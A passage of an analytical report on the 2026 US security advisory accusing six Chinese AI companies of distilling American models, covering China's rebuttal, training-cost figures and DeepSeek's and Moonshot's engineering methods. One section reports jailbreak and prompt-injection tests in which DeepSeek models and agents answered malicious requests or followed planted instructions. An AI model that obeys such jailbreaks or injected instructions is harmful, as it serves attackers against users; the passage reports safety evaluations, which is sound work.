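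The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, also raised the concern that small gains from distillation could grow over time. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, an ability copied today could help a Chinese company build others that it never copied. CNAS pointed to MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes evidence of military interest in distillation. That interest is not evidence of the unauthorised distillation the agencies allege, because an army that wants a small model to run on equipment in the field can distil it from a Chinese model or an open-weight American one instead of Claude or GPT.

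Sokhansanj, a legal scholar, objects more generally that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. A Chinese military with good AI would concern Washington whether or not that AI was trained on American models' replies. Distillation adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes China's models better than they would otherwise have been. For cyberattacks, that contribution may still be modest, given how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the leading American models in the British test.

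The harms are also in tension with NSTM-4, in which Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. If he is right, the models pose less of a military threat than the September warnings suggest. Both can be true, since a model may fall well short of Claude and still be much better than its developer could have made alone. But then the agencies should not treat a narrow gap on benchmarks as proof of how much ability the Chinese companies took.

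### Where weak safeguards come from

American officials also say that distillation produces powerful models without proportionate safeguards. Kratsios wrote in NSTM-4 that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

"Strip" is a misleading word because the student model, which is trained on an American model's replies, never had that model's protections. American developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a virus more dangerous, and they run separate filters over prompts and replies. A company that collects replies about coding and legal work gets few refusals for its student to learn from, and it would probably discard any it did get. The filters stay on the provider's servers.

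The developer of a copied model can still add protections, but published tests suggest that DeepSeek did not add enough. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read during a task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models.

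This shows a large difference in safeguards but not its cause. An earlier test by the American networking company Cisco, in January 2025, is more useful for investigating the cause because its results for American models varied so widely. Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts with an automated jailbreak, which succeeded 100% of the time against R1, 96% against Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. Unauthorised distillation doesn't explain the failures of Llama and GPT-4o. The 60-percentage-point gap between OpenAI's two models suggests that much depends on how a developer trains a particular model.

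Both tests came before Kimi K3 and the current models from Z.AI and Alibaba. A result for DeepSeek is also weak evidence about the other five companies.

DeepSeek's own account also suggests that the developer's choices affect safety. In the longer version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as about equal to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that an external risk control system made its service considerably safer. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system. They can also fine-tune the model to refuse fewer requests, as with any open-weight model, American or Chinese.

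The agencies' concern is stronger without the claim that distillation strips out safeguards. If distillation brings dangerous abilities sooner to companies that spend little on safeguards and publish their weights, it increases the risk even though it removes no protection. This argument applies only to abilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as finding security flaws, and not to a student model that learned customer service from Claude.

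### What the agencies ask of American companies

The agencies recommend three immediate actions, all voluntary. The first is to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use. They suggest comparing each subscriber's usage with the subscription's price, and watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large business. If a flat-fee account runs at its limit day and night, a program may be sharing it among many users, because one person rarely uses that much.

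The agencies also want providers to alter their replies to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. These changes are meant to make a reply less useful for training but still usable for someone who only wants the answer. Providers would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the suspects, who could otherwise switch to another route. A provider would therefore have to distinguish a distiller from a researcher or a high-volume corporate customer by behaviour alone, and SecureWorld expects providers to miss some distillers and wrongly suspect some legitimate users.

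Finally, the agencies ask model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. A campaign of one million requests could be spread evenly over 10,000 accounts at four providers. Each account would send only 100 requests, which looks like ordinary use, and each provider would see only a quarter of the total. If the four compared payment details and the wording of prompts, they could find the pattern much more easily. But they are competitors, and SecureWorld pointed out that they have no established way to share such information. The agencies did not say who should set one up, or what legal protection the participants would have.

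## China's answer

China's government answered the advisory within a day. At a press conference in Beijing on 9 September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged Washington to refrain from "making unfounded accusations and smearing China". She said China's AI had developed through self-reliance and open cooperation, and that the two countries should work together more, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The embassy had already called the White House's April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

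The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out that Mao did not dispute any of the allegations about individual companies, or the agencies' account of how those companies routed requests and shared subscriptions. The Commerce Ministry published a much longer statement the same day, which doesn't address those details either but contains most of the government's arguments.

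### Facts and law

China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It offered no counter-evidence and cited no law.

The ministry is right that the agencies published no account records or training data. The state-run Global Times said that the advisory "provided no evidence" in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, made the narrower criticism in *美国情报机构及FBI称中国6家AI公司蒸馏* (2026) that the agencies gave no evidence that Chinese officials knew of the practice. These are good reasons to call the accusation unproven, but they do not show that it is false, which the phrase "no factual basis" implies.

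The ministry had tried in July to show that the accusation, which then concerned Kimi K3, was false. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), it pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American and Chinese models, and to Chinese models that already lead the world in some skills. The short interval does not rule out copying from earlier American models. The second point is stronger, because K3 had just taken first place on a public ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). If a model beats all the models it was allegedly copied from at some skill, its developer has probably done useful work of its own, though it may still have used those models' replies.

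In July the ministry wrote of Chinese companies' "so-called 'distillation'" of American models. In September it dropped the "so-called" when it complained that Washington had threatened sanctions over Chinese companies' distillation activities. The ministry put more weight on defending the practice in September, but the new wording isn't an admission, since distillation activities could include lawful distillation.

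The legal part of the claim is easier to defend. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance said that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on. The specialist thought this was why American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing. But a company can break a contract or commit fraud even if no law mentions distillation.

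The ministry next claimed that distillation is a neutral technique that model developers everywhere use, and that it helps close development gaps and brings AI to poorer countries. Nobody in the dispute denies that the technique is neutral and widely used. The agencies and Anthropic object to distillation without permission. To answer them, the ministry would have to explain why permission doesn't matter, which it tries to do in its arguments about double standards and unfair terms.

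### American companies that use Chinese models

The ministry said American companies have disclosed in their own research reports that they distilled Chinese models extensively. The clearest example is Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, released in 2025, which Nvidia trained on more than 26 million examples written by Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek's R1. The examples covered reasoning, code, mathematics, conversation and the use of software tools. Nvidia's technical paper on the Llama-Nemotron models calls R1 a "teacher", as the Chinese business site Huxiu noted in *美国指控中国AI企业工业规模蒸馏模型，商务部驳斥称于事无凭于法无据* (2026).

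That is more examples than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that "industrial scale" alone does not make distillation wrong. In a second documented case, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 data for its Inkling model.

Cursor, an American coding tool, relied on a Chinese model in a different way. In March 2026 its maker launched Composer 2 and promoted it as a frontier-level coding model. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that developers then found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its API responses, and that co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the company had built it on Kimi K2.5. A colleague of Sanger's said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2.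 Cursor started from Moonshot's weights and continued training them, which is not distillation. In one respect this went further than distillation, because Cursor got the whole model and not just its replies.

Chinese media have also used weaker examples. China News Service's *中国AI靠蒸馏“窃取美国知识产权”？* (2026) cited a new Anthropic model that reportedly identified itself as Qwen. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that Anthropic had distilled Qwen, because a model can pick up another model's name from the many chatbot-written texts on the web. The same caution should apply when a Chinese model calls itself Claude.

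The usual reply is that the American companies had permission. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and said explicitly that this includes distillation. Alibaba released Qwen3 235B under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Nvidia could download both models and generate as many examples as it liked without false accounts or resellers. The terms for Claude and GPT forbid such use, and if the agencies' account is correct, the Chinese companies knew this and took steps to avoid detection.

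Chinese commentators have several answers. Huxiu accepts that a clear line could be drawn between proper and improper conduct. It says a provider can use contract, anti-fraud or data law against someone who opens accounts under a false identity, misuses a payment method or bypasses a technical barrier. It objects that the security agencies have judged Chinese companies as a group instead of judging each case. It also says that breaking a company's terms of service is not the same as stealing state secrets.

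Fudan University's analysis, published in May, instead questions whether Americans have applied the rule consistently. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots, were trained on text from OpenAI's closed GPT models. Both are much closer to what the Chinese companies are accused of than Nvidia's case is, and Washington did not call them theft. But both were small academic projects, and Stanford limited Alpaca to research partly because of OpenAI's terms. The Fudan analysis also mentions that Anthropic faced a lawsuit over pirated books.

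The double-standard argument works better against the wording of the accusation than against its substance. Nvidia and Moonshot may have used the same technique, but only Nvidia clearly had the developer's consent. Huxiu's answer doesn't remove that difference, but it makes a good case that a breach of terms should lead to a lawsuit rather than a security advisory, at least if the harm is mainly commercial. The agencies would reply that the harm is also military.

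### User terms and private interests

The Commerce Ministry answers the permission argument by calling the terms themselves unfair. It accuses "certain US AI companies" of abusing their competitive advantages by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. The Chinese expression for such terms, *bawang tiaokuan* (literally "overlord clauses"), commonly refers to conditions that a powerful seller imposes on customers who can't negotiate. The ministry suspects the advisory was intended to endorse these clauses. It also describes AI as a global resource that should be open to all on fair terms.

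The geographic restrictions are broad enough to shut out Chinese hospitals and schools that have no interest in training a model, along with the six companies. Whether that is an abuse of market power is a question for competition law, and China has access controls of its own. The ministry focused on these restrictions, but the ban on building competing models is more important. It applies to customers in every country, including the US. If Anthropic opened Claude to China, Moonshot could buy access under its own name but would still be barred from using the replies to train Kimi.

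The ministry also claims that Washington is tying the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security and using state agencies to interfere in ordinary business. This claim has some support, since the companies complained before the government made its accusation. Anthropic, for example, took a complaint to the Senate in June.

Huxiu tried to estimate how much money is at stake. It put OpenAI's target valuation at up to $1 trillion and Anthropic's valuation at $2 trillion. If investors pay 30 times annual profit and a company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, those valuations need yearly revenue of

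$1 trillion ÷ 30 ÷ 0.25 ≈ $133 billion for OpenAI

$2 trillion ÷ 30 ÷ 0.25 ≈ $267 billion for Anthropic

According to Huxiu, the two companies would have to increase their revenue by another three to four times. They can do so only if customers keep paying a premium for closed models, which is less likely when an open-weight model can do 80% or 90% of the same tasks for much less. The Next Web wrote that the advisory attributes the Chinese models' lower prices to theft, and so affects the market regardless of its value as intelligence.

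The American companies therefore have a strong motive to complain. That motive is little help in judging whether the complaint is true, because a company that really had lost valuable work to a competitor would have it too. The agencies were also not simply acting for American capital as a whole, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta pressed the government not to restrict distillation.

The agencies recommend identity checks, monitoring and sharing warnings between companies, each of which is a normal way to protect a service. Huxiu also worries that together these measures could become a system like the end-user checks in chip export controls, in which a provider asks who a customer works for and what they will eventually do with the answers. A company's terms of service would then be the first layer of a state export control. The recommendations are voluntary, so this is a prediction, but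 it is a reasonable one because the US already uses such checks for chips.

### The threat to retaliate

The ministry said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation. It did not name any measures. The advisory imposed no penalties, so that condition had not yet been met.

The ministry had possible US sanctions and technology restrictions in mind. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that financial sanctions and the Entity List were both options for companies that carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation (DW, 2026). The Commerce Department uses the Entity List to restrict foreign companies' access to American technology. DW noted that a listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services, which would hurt it far more than losing its Claude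 accounts.

In the same paragraph as the threat, the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" and noted that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. With Trump and Xi expected to meet later that month, The Next Web thought neither side would benefit from arguing in detail about who had trained on whose outputs. That may partly explain why the Chinese replies were so general.

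### What the companies have said

The six companies have said much less than their government. None immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory on 8 September, according to Deccan Chronicle. As of the next day, no company was known to have publicly rebutted the specific claims, according to The Next Web.

Moonshot had given the fullest reply, but to an earlier charge. On 21 July, the day before Kratsios accused the company, its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, responded to rumours that K3 was a distilled model. Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang denied K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and said the core of its improvement came from original work on its architecture. His statement could be true even if Moonshot had used Claude's replies for part of K3's fine-tuning. It therefore contradicts the agencies' claim that distillation is "the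 core" of Moonshot's strategy, but not necessarily their claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude data. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

DeepSeek had said in 2025, in the longer version of its R1 paper, that it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the late stage of pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from those models. This statement does not cover the data DeepSeek used for fine-tuning. The Global Times asked Alibaba about Anthropic's accusation that operators linked to Alibaba had distilled Claude, but Alibaba had not answered by 25 June, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

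The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt. A company that faces possible sanctions has good reason to let its government speak for it, and a detailed denial could give American investigators something to check. Moonshot was also reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, where a false public statement could do it harm. Still, on the Chinese side, only the companies know what went into their training data, so the ministries' denials are weak evidence unless the companies also deny the accusation.

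### Chinese experts who concede more

Some experts quoted in Chinese media defend the companies without denying that they used American models. An Bo, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the Global Times that the claim that "distillation is the core" did not fit the public evidence, whether or not the companies had used American models' outputs. An pointed to the companies' record of efficient engineering, which outsiders can check. This position is more careful than the ministry's because it would still hold if some copying were proven.

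Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, criticised Washington for turning a dispute about intellectual property and service terms into one about national security. Feng (2026) reported in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部* that Liu also advised Chinese companies not to respond merely by looking for other ways to access American models. Liu said they should pay more attention to intellectual property, terms of service and data rules, so as not to give the other side an opening. This advice suggests that the accusation may have some factual basis.

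The Fudan analysis from May goes further, calling distillation a shortcut that cannot replace deeper innovation and predicting that American countermeasures may suddenly raise the cost of late-stage training and create a shortage of good synthetic data. Huxiu also expects tighter access to raise costs for some Chinese companies and push them towards domestic models. Both forecasts depend on the assumption that at least some Chinese developers train on American models' replies. The writers show no sign of inside knowledge, so their assumption doesn't prove anything about the six companies, but it does suggest that informed people in China consider the practice real and useful, and disagree with Washington mainly about how much it matters.

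## The argument that efficient engineering explains the Chinese gains

An Bo defended the Chinese companies by pointing to their record of efficient engineering. Outsiders can examine much of that record, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish their models' weights and describe in papers how they built them. If the papers are accurate, these companies found several ways to train a strong model on far fewer chips than most people thought necessary. They could then have achieved their low prices and quick progress with much less copying, or none.

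### Running only part of the model

The biggest saving in DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, comes from leaving most of its parameters unused for any given token. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), nearly all of V3's 61 layers have 256 experts, of which the router picks eight. One more expert in each of these layers processes every token.

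V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. Each token costs about

6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations in V3

6 × 671 billion = 4,026 billion operations in a dense model of the same size

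V3 has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. That ratio overstates how much computation V3 saves, because a dense model of the same size, which would use all its parameters for every token, would probably be better than V3. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison. It uses 11 times as many parameters per token as V3, but in DeepSeek's own tests the pretrained version of V3 beat Llama's on most benchmarks. For example, V3 scored 61.6% on a set of mathematics problems, against Llama's 49.0%. V3 did worse on some reading tests.

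Mixture-of-experts models existed before DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek divided the experts more finely and found a better way to spread work evenly among them. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others are underused. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses, and lowers that number slightly after any training step in which the expert was overloaded.

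The experts are spread across many machines, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and rearranged the work so that chips could exchange data for one batch while computing another.

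### Smaller caches and rougher numbers

To write each new token of a reply, a model uses all the earlier ones. The software avoids repeating work by storing two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, in a cache. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that with long documents this cache takes up so much memory that it becomes a bottleneck.

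V3 does this looking back with an attention mechanism of 128 parallel parts, each using a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. An uncompressed cache would hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a summary from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, and 64 mark the token's position.

At two bytes per number, the cache for a document of 128,000 tokens would shrink from about 512 gigabytes to 9. Other developers also save memory, often by having groups of the parallel parts share keys and values. With eight groups, V3 would store 2,048 numbers per token and layer, about 3.6 times as many as with DeepSeek's compression. The compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helps with training, because the model writes millions of long attempts during reinforcement learning.

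DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. If a whole table of numbers shares one scale, a single huge value can make the small ones round to zero. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model.

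Its engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. The engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions, and kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for the most sensitive steps. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

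### Cheaper trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the training software has to judge whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. The common method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the score. That model is usually about as large as the first, so it needs a lot of memory and computing. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without it. The model answers each question several times, and the software turns each answer's score r into an "advantage" A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

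A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If only one of the 16 had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question influences training more.

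GRPO saves money more than it improves results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, but came close after careful tuning.

Moonshot's best-known contribution is to the optimiser, the rule that turns the results of each training step into changes to the parameters. For nearly a decade almost everyone used AdamW, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). AdamW sets the size of each parameter's change separately. A newer optimiser called Muon adjusts each table of parameters as a whole, evening out the change so that a few dominant patterns do not crowd out the rest.

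Moonshot made two adjustments that let Muon work on large models, according to *MuonAll* (2025). It added weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and rescaled the changes made to each table of parameters. It then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW. Muon keeps one running record per parameter where AdamW keeps two, which halves the optimiser's memory use, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

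DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, so Muon had no part in V3's low cost.

### The $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
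| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so this is an estimate of what the same computing time would cost to rent.

DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining is plausible. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 222 billion operations per token takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in that many GPU-hours, each chip would have to perform roughly 343 trillion operations per second, about a third of the H800's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. Anyone can confirm the number of active parameters from the published weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek for the number of training tokens.

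The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. US stocks fell sharply. If a small Chinese company could come close to OpenAI for $6 million, American companies might need far fewer chips and data centres than investors had assumed. Many people called the release a "Sputnik moment", according to Just Security.

The $5.6 million figure is for V3, though much of the coverage treated it as the whole cost of R1. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes part of a design to see how much it matters.) The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning data.

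Critics pointed this out at once. According to Fortune (2025), the hedge fund manager Gavin Baker accepted that R1 ran faster and more cheaply than OpenAI's o1 but called the $6 million figure wildly misleading. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only expense. Lambert also criticised the figure in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, then added a note that he objected mainly to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself. He also wrote that only three to five other laboratories had done DeepSeek's kind of optimisation well.

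The NSA, CISA and FBI object instead that the figure omits the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld takes them to mean that American companies' research spending paid for at least part of DeepSeek's efficiency.

The agencies are right that the figure does not cover everything V3 depended on, but unauthorised distillation probably explains little of why it is so low. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. If they were as long as R1's fine-tuning examples (about 5,400 tokens on average), buying them all from an American provider would have cost around $120,000 at the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, adding 2% to the total.

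Pretraining used over 95% of the GPU-hours, and replies from American models would not have reduced the cost of processing 14.8 trillion tokens. The replies could have saved money indirectly if good fine-tuning data let DeepSeek reach the same quality with a smaller model or a shorter pretraining run. The agencies have not published an estimate of any such saving.

The dates are also a problem for the charge. The agencies say distillation contributed to the training of both V3 and R1. But the American models they list for DeepSeek include Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after the original V3 and R1. Only the older GPT-4 variants on the list could have contributed to the model that cost $5.576 million. The newer models may have helped with the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but the $5.576 million doesn't cover those versions.

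### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

On 17 September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, thought to be the first such paper on a major language model. It contains the best evidence that a company can train a model to reason well without using another company's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek started with the pretrained version of V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. Instead, it gave the model questions with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the AIME, a math competition for American high school students. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

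The model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, so it learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. The roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek may have been useful, but they could not have replaced training on this scale.

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and often ignored instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek took thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite some of them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned the model on them. DeepSeek then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

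These later stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%. But R1 followed 83.3% of prompts in a test of precise instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, and scored 53.3% on a test of editing code in several languages, up from 12.2%. One of the largest jumps in the coding score came when DeepSeek added examples of software engineering and other non-reasoning tasks to the fine-tuning data. The company said it had made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

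The efficiency argument is therefore strongest for mathematics and similar problems, where a program can check the answer. It is weaker for software engineering, legal work and customer service, which are among the skills the agencies say the Chinese companies targeted. More of R1's ability in such areas came from example answers, which a competitor's model can supply.

R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 would cover 147,000 GPU-hours.

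DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included web pages with OpenAI answers. The data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, which, according to the paper's supplement, allowed V3 to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero therefore built on what V3 had already learned, and some of that may have come from OpenAI by way of the web.

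Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

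A published paper is limited evidence on this point, because DeepSeek did not release the training data and the reviewers could not inspect it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside study from April 2025, said R1-Zero's reasoning data came "from unknown sources". The supplement to DeepSeek's paper later gave the number and type of questions, including 26,000 in mathematics, but a critic objected in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text describes the data in a single sentence. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, but he was referring to the methods, which others can now test and improve.

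The denial is also limited to reasoning examples from OpenAI, and does not cover other kinds of answers or other companies' models. About 200,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples did not involve reasoning, and DeepSeek reused some of these from V3. DeepSeek had generated V3's non-reasoning examples with an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, and had people check them. If V2.5 had learned from GPT-4's answers, R1 could have inherited some of their content even if DeepSeek copied nothing from OpenAI while training R1.

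### The 2026 models

The companies have kept reducing the computation their models need. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026), DeepSeek kept its mixture-of-experts design almost unchanged, adopted the Muon optimizer, and replaced V3's attention mechanism with one that compresses the stored information further and uses only part of it.

In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model with 552 billion parameters in its main part and another 196 billion in a component called Engram. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Even the higher figure is under 3% of the main part, compared with 5.5% for V3. For most of the prompt, the model skips the full calculation in its second half, and several layers share one cache. Agents that read long documents and web pages benefit most, because they read much more text than they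 write.

Z.AI made a bolder claim when it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is in that range.

So far this is only the company's own claim. Even if it holds up, comparing total parameters can't show which model took less computation to train. The total mostly determines how much memory a model needs, while the amount of computation depends on how many parameters are active for each token. A three-trillion-parameter model that uses few of them per token could take about as much computation to train as GLM-5.4. The comparison also can't show whether a smaller model does so well because of its design or its training data.

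The same article contains some evidence that efficient engineering does not fully explain the gains. Z.AI missed a planned November release of a larger model, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If engineering alone had produced Z.AI's gains, losing access to American models' answers should not have delayed the release. The claim about safeguards comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

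### What outsiders have reproduced

Other researchers have tested several of these methods. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists many teams that used GRPO with simple rewards for correct answers, as DeepSeek had. Several, including those behind Skywork-OR1 and DeepScaleR, started from small models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, so their results show that the algorithm works but not that it works without first training on another model's answers. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is better evidence of that, because the company applied reinforcement learning directly to its own pretrained model, using 130,000 problems.

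Outside results for Muon vary. *Muon* (2025) tested it on mixture-of-experts models with compressed attention and found that the optimiser needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's computing to reach the same loss, which matches Moonshot's claim. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a much smaller gain, with 10% to 15% fewer tokens for the same loss. Differences in batch size or in how carefully each team tuned AdamW might explain the gap. Z.AI and DeepSeek have adopted Muon, which suggests that the saving is real even if it is less than half.

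Outsiders can also check how much hardware the models need to run. *GLM-5* (2026) lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI among the services that host Z.AI's model, and a company that hosts a model knows how many chips the model needs. However, none of these studies repeated V3's full training run, so outsiders have confirmed the main techniques but not the total training cost.

The methods reduce the computing time needed to process each token, regardless of its content or source. DeepSeek combined them with distillation in V3. It generated V3's reasoning examples with the help of an internal version of R1, and reported that this notably improved the model's reasoning. If it had used Claude's answers instead, it would have reported the same architecture and 8-bit arithmetic, and almost the same number of GPU-hours.

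## The American objection to restricting distillation

DeepSeek used one of its own models to teach another, which is ordinary practice in the United States too. In July 2026, American companies began publicly defending distillation because they feared that the campaign against Chinese copying would lead Washington to restrict the technique itself, or the open-weight models that many of them build on.

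### The July letter

On 20 July, news reports said the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the joint letter on 24 July in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). The first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credited Microsoft with organising the letter and counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

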